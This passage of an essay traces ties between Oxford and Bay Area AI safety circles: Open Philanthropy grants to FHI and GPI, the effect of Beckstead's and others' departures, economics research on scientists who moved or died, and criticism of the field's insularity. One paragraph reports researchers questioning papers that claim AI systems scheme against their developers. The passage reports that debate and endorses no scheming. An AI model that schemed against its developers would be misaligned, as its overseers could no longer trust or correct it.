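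Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network. Removing 100 raised the share of collaborations that stayed within one field from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 200 raised it to 89.7%. The top 1%'s share of the paths between the fields fell to zero after the first 100 were removed, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But it also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks, so the drop can't reflect a weakness specific to the link between safety and ethics.

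Nobody has made the same calculation for Oxford and the Bay Area. Both circles are on the safety side of that divide, so more paths probably join them, but the comparison doesn't show how many more.

### What happened when people left

Removing people from a table is a thought experiment, but some of the people who linked the circles did leave. Beckstead's departure from Open Philanthropy in November 2021 looks like a good test. He was the named investigator for FHI's 2017 grant and the much larger 2018 awards, so if the money had depended on him, it should have stopped when he left.

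Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), worth about $20.4 million. The two that Beckstead examined account for 70% of this. The most recent was $400,000 for administrative and operating costs, which Open Philanthropy paid through Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021, the same month Beckstead changed jobs. Open Philanthropy had probably begun examining the grant before he left, so it is poor evidence that FHI's funding could survive without him.

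The lack of a later grant is weak evidence of the opposite. FHI's fundraising was frozen and much of its 2018 award was unspent, so Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to send more, whoever worked there.

According to Open Philanthropy, the same committee decided the size of FHI's 2020 grants for research scholars and of a $939,263 grant for doctoral places. In 2021 the foundation named the committee as the investigator for a further $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes. These grants total about $5.6 million, more than a quarter of the foundation's funding for FHI. Beckstead may have sat on the committee, but the recommendation no longer rested on one named person.

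GPI provides a cleaner test of whether Open Philanthropy's link with Oxford depended on Beckstead. The foundation recommended £2,005,206 over two years for the institute, following up its support from June 2021. It converted this to $2,296,001, or about $1.15 to the pound. Between June 2021 and GPI's closure, the pound was that low only in the autumn of 2022, so the foundation was almost certainly still funding an Oxford institute on this scale about a year after Beckstead left. Since he had never worked at GPI, this shows that the foundation's link with Oxford survived his departure, but not that FHI would have done equally well.

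Both circles had time to prepare for most of these changes, but Bostrom's seven-month suspension in 2023 was sudden. That year, Robert Long in California and Patrick Butlin in Oxford finished their report on AI consciousness. Sandberg records that FHI and the Foresight Institute, the Californian nonprofit that Eric Drexler co-founded, also held a workshop in Oxford on copying human brains in software. The workshop's month is unconfirmed, so it may have fallen outside the suspension. Seven months is also too short to learn much about new projects, since people can keep working from plans they have already made.

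When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, it predicted in its closing statement that its alumni would continue to work on the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere. Many did, and some links between the two circles also continued, including Long and Butlin's work together and the San Francisco foundation's interest in Oxford research, now through Forethought.

The links that lasted were mostly between people who had already written together or between a funder and a new grantee. FHI had also given strangers a reason to meet, through its visitors, summer fellows and crowded lunch room. Any loss of those meetings would be much harder to see, because the papers and friendships they might have led to would never have begun.

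### Movers and dead scientists

Economists have studied what happens after a person moves and after an important person is gone, using far larger samples than Oxford and Berkeley could provide.

In *Gone but not forgotten* (2006), Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale used patent citations to trace how ideas spread from inventors who had moved between cities. Knowledge flowed from these inventors back to their old cities at a rate about 50% higher than if they had never lived there. Agrawal and his colleagues attributed the difference to friendships and working relationships that outlasted the move.

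If this applies to research on AI safety, someone who leaves Oxford for Berkeley remains useful to Oxford for years. Evans's old Oxford colleagues may still read him closely, even though his Oxford co-authors had disappeared from his papers by 2024. Citing a former colleague's work takes less effort than writing a paper with them. Counting how often Oxford researchers cited him before and after his move would be a better comparison with the inventors.

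The research on deaths is closer to the question of dependence. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. A sudden death is a good natural experiment because, unlike a resignation, it has nothing to do with how the co-authors' own work was going.

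A lasting loss of 5% to 8% is serious but not a collapse. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, while living nearby made less difference. This gives some support to the view that shared ideas mattered more than personal contact.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then studied how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected whole fields. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, often with new ideas. A field can therefore gain from losing its best-connected person if others had been reluctant to compete with them.

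Life scientists have thousands of laboratories and stable public funding, though, while for years AI safety had a few dozen people and one very large donor. Losing one person out of 30 would probably do more damage than these averages suggest. However, the people who left FHI are still alive, and most of them still answer email.

### One funder, the same forums and the same ideas

People in Oxford and Berkeley read the same websites, worried about the same risks and took money from the same foundation. Those ties may have led people to move between the two places, and the movers may not have connected the two circles at all.

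In a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask who links Oxford with the Bay Area, because a single community has members in both.

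If movers create the links, people in the two places should start working together after someone moves, whereas if ideas and forums create them, the work should come first. In research, the work usually came first. Evans and Brundage both had co-authors at the San Francisco organisations they later joined, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were corresponding before either had an institute.

The funding fits better with the explanation that the links depended on a few people. Open Philanthropy made its large grants to FHI after Beckstead had moved to the foundation and argued for them. But in 2017 the foundation had few other places to fund this kind of work, so it might have funded FHI without him, perhaps later or with a smaller grant.

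The claim of a complete merger is harder to accept. When Evans moved, he replaced nearly all of his collaborators, though he could have kept them if Oxford and Berkeley had been one community. People who knew both places also told Oliver Habryka that researchers in Berkeley worked and thought differently from those at FHI. Ahmed and her colleagues are probably right about the shared forums, vocabulary and concerns, but where people worked still seems to have determined whom they worked with.

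The shared funder, Open Philanthropy, is a more serious alternative explanation for the links between the two circles. Around the end of 2021, it made grants to FHI and Giving What We Can, both from Oxford, and to Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both from the Bay Area. Redwood's grant of $9.42 million was more than nine times as large as the two Oxford grants combined. Some of the foundation's staff knew people in both places and could have told each group about the other even if nobody had moved.

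Other donors gave much less. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records a $17,000 grant in 2021 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. That was about half of one per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave FHI's early-career programmes that year. The grant supported GovAI, then still part of FHI, and went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so it linked Oxford and the Bay Area without depending on Open Philanthropy.

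The FTX Future Fund granted around $100 million before it closed, according to the EA Forum's entry on the fund. The entry lists four people besides Beckstead who ran it. At least two of them, William MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also had ties to the existing network, having worked or interned at an Oxford institute.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was still funding work in both places after FTX collapsed. It has never withdrawn from both, so nobody knows how that would affect the links between them. The closest case is Lightcone, which lost the foundation's support and cut its budget by more than half, but kept LessWrong open. If the foundation did withdraw, old colleagues would probably stay in touch for a while, but a contact in Berkeley would be less useful to a young researcher in Oxford if nobody in Berkeley could afford to hire.

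The table of careers cannot register this kind of dependence, because it lists people's posts and not who paid for them.

### Insularity

The overlapping ties that protect the network against departures have also drawn criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers and funders who live and work in a few buildings in a few cities may mistake groupthink for truth. It puts the foundation's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024, and discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder. One of its examples is METR, which tests leading companies' AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at such companies, and it also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

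The article also cites researchers who study claims that AI systems scheme against their developers. They noted that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers making these claims. They saw a risk like the one in ape language research some 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. They took scheming seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

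Some of the defence comes from people interviewed for the same article. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, said it was far easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Transformer acknowledges that academics also tend to marry and befriend each other, and that a field that had few people for a decade was bound to become close-knit.

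These replies explain why the field is insular but don't show that its conclusions are sound. Speed is a good reason to skip a slow journal, but not to avoid outside critics altogether, since a critic can read a draft in a week. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at the usual conferences. One reason, which has nothing to do with speed, was that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

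Burt's theory helps explain why the same ties can be a strength and a weakness. He also called contacts who know each other "redundant", but as a criticism, because they tend to tell you the same things. If four people can each connect FHI with Open Philanthropy, the connection survives when one of them leaves. But if all four learned about AI risk from the same books and colleagues, the foundation may get the same opinion from each of them. An outside review, like the one of MIRI's work, is one way to get a different opinion.

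*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads Ahmed and her colleagues' study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check their work. Researchers could do this without reducing their social ties.

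Such rules would help only if outsiders made the effort to look. A reader who replied to Transformer thought they were unlikely to do so at present, because researchers who talk mainly to each other have not learned to explain their work to anyone else.
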